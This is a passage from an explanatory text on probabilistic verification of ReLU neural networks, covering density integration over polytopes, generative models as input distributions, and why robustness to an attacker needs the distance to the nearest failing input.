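Computation also becomes harder. Exact methods must integrate a density over each polytope instead of computing its volume. The guarantees for random walks extend from uniform to log-concave densities, but those have a single peak, whereas a collection of images usually forms many separate clusters. A second network that turns Gaussian random numbers into realistic images can avoid this problem. If it is also a ReLU network, the two combine into a single ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, often far fewer than there are pixels.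 How well the resulting probability applies to real images depends on how realistic the generated images are.

An attacker can choose an input that would almost never occur by chance, even under a realistic distribution. Webb and co-authors note that the failing inputs may have probability zero under the chosen distribution. Assessing robustness to an attacker therefore requires the distance to the nearest failing input or a proof that the permitted set contains none.
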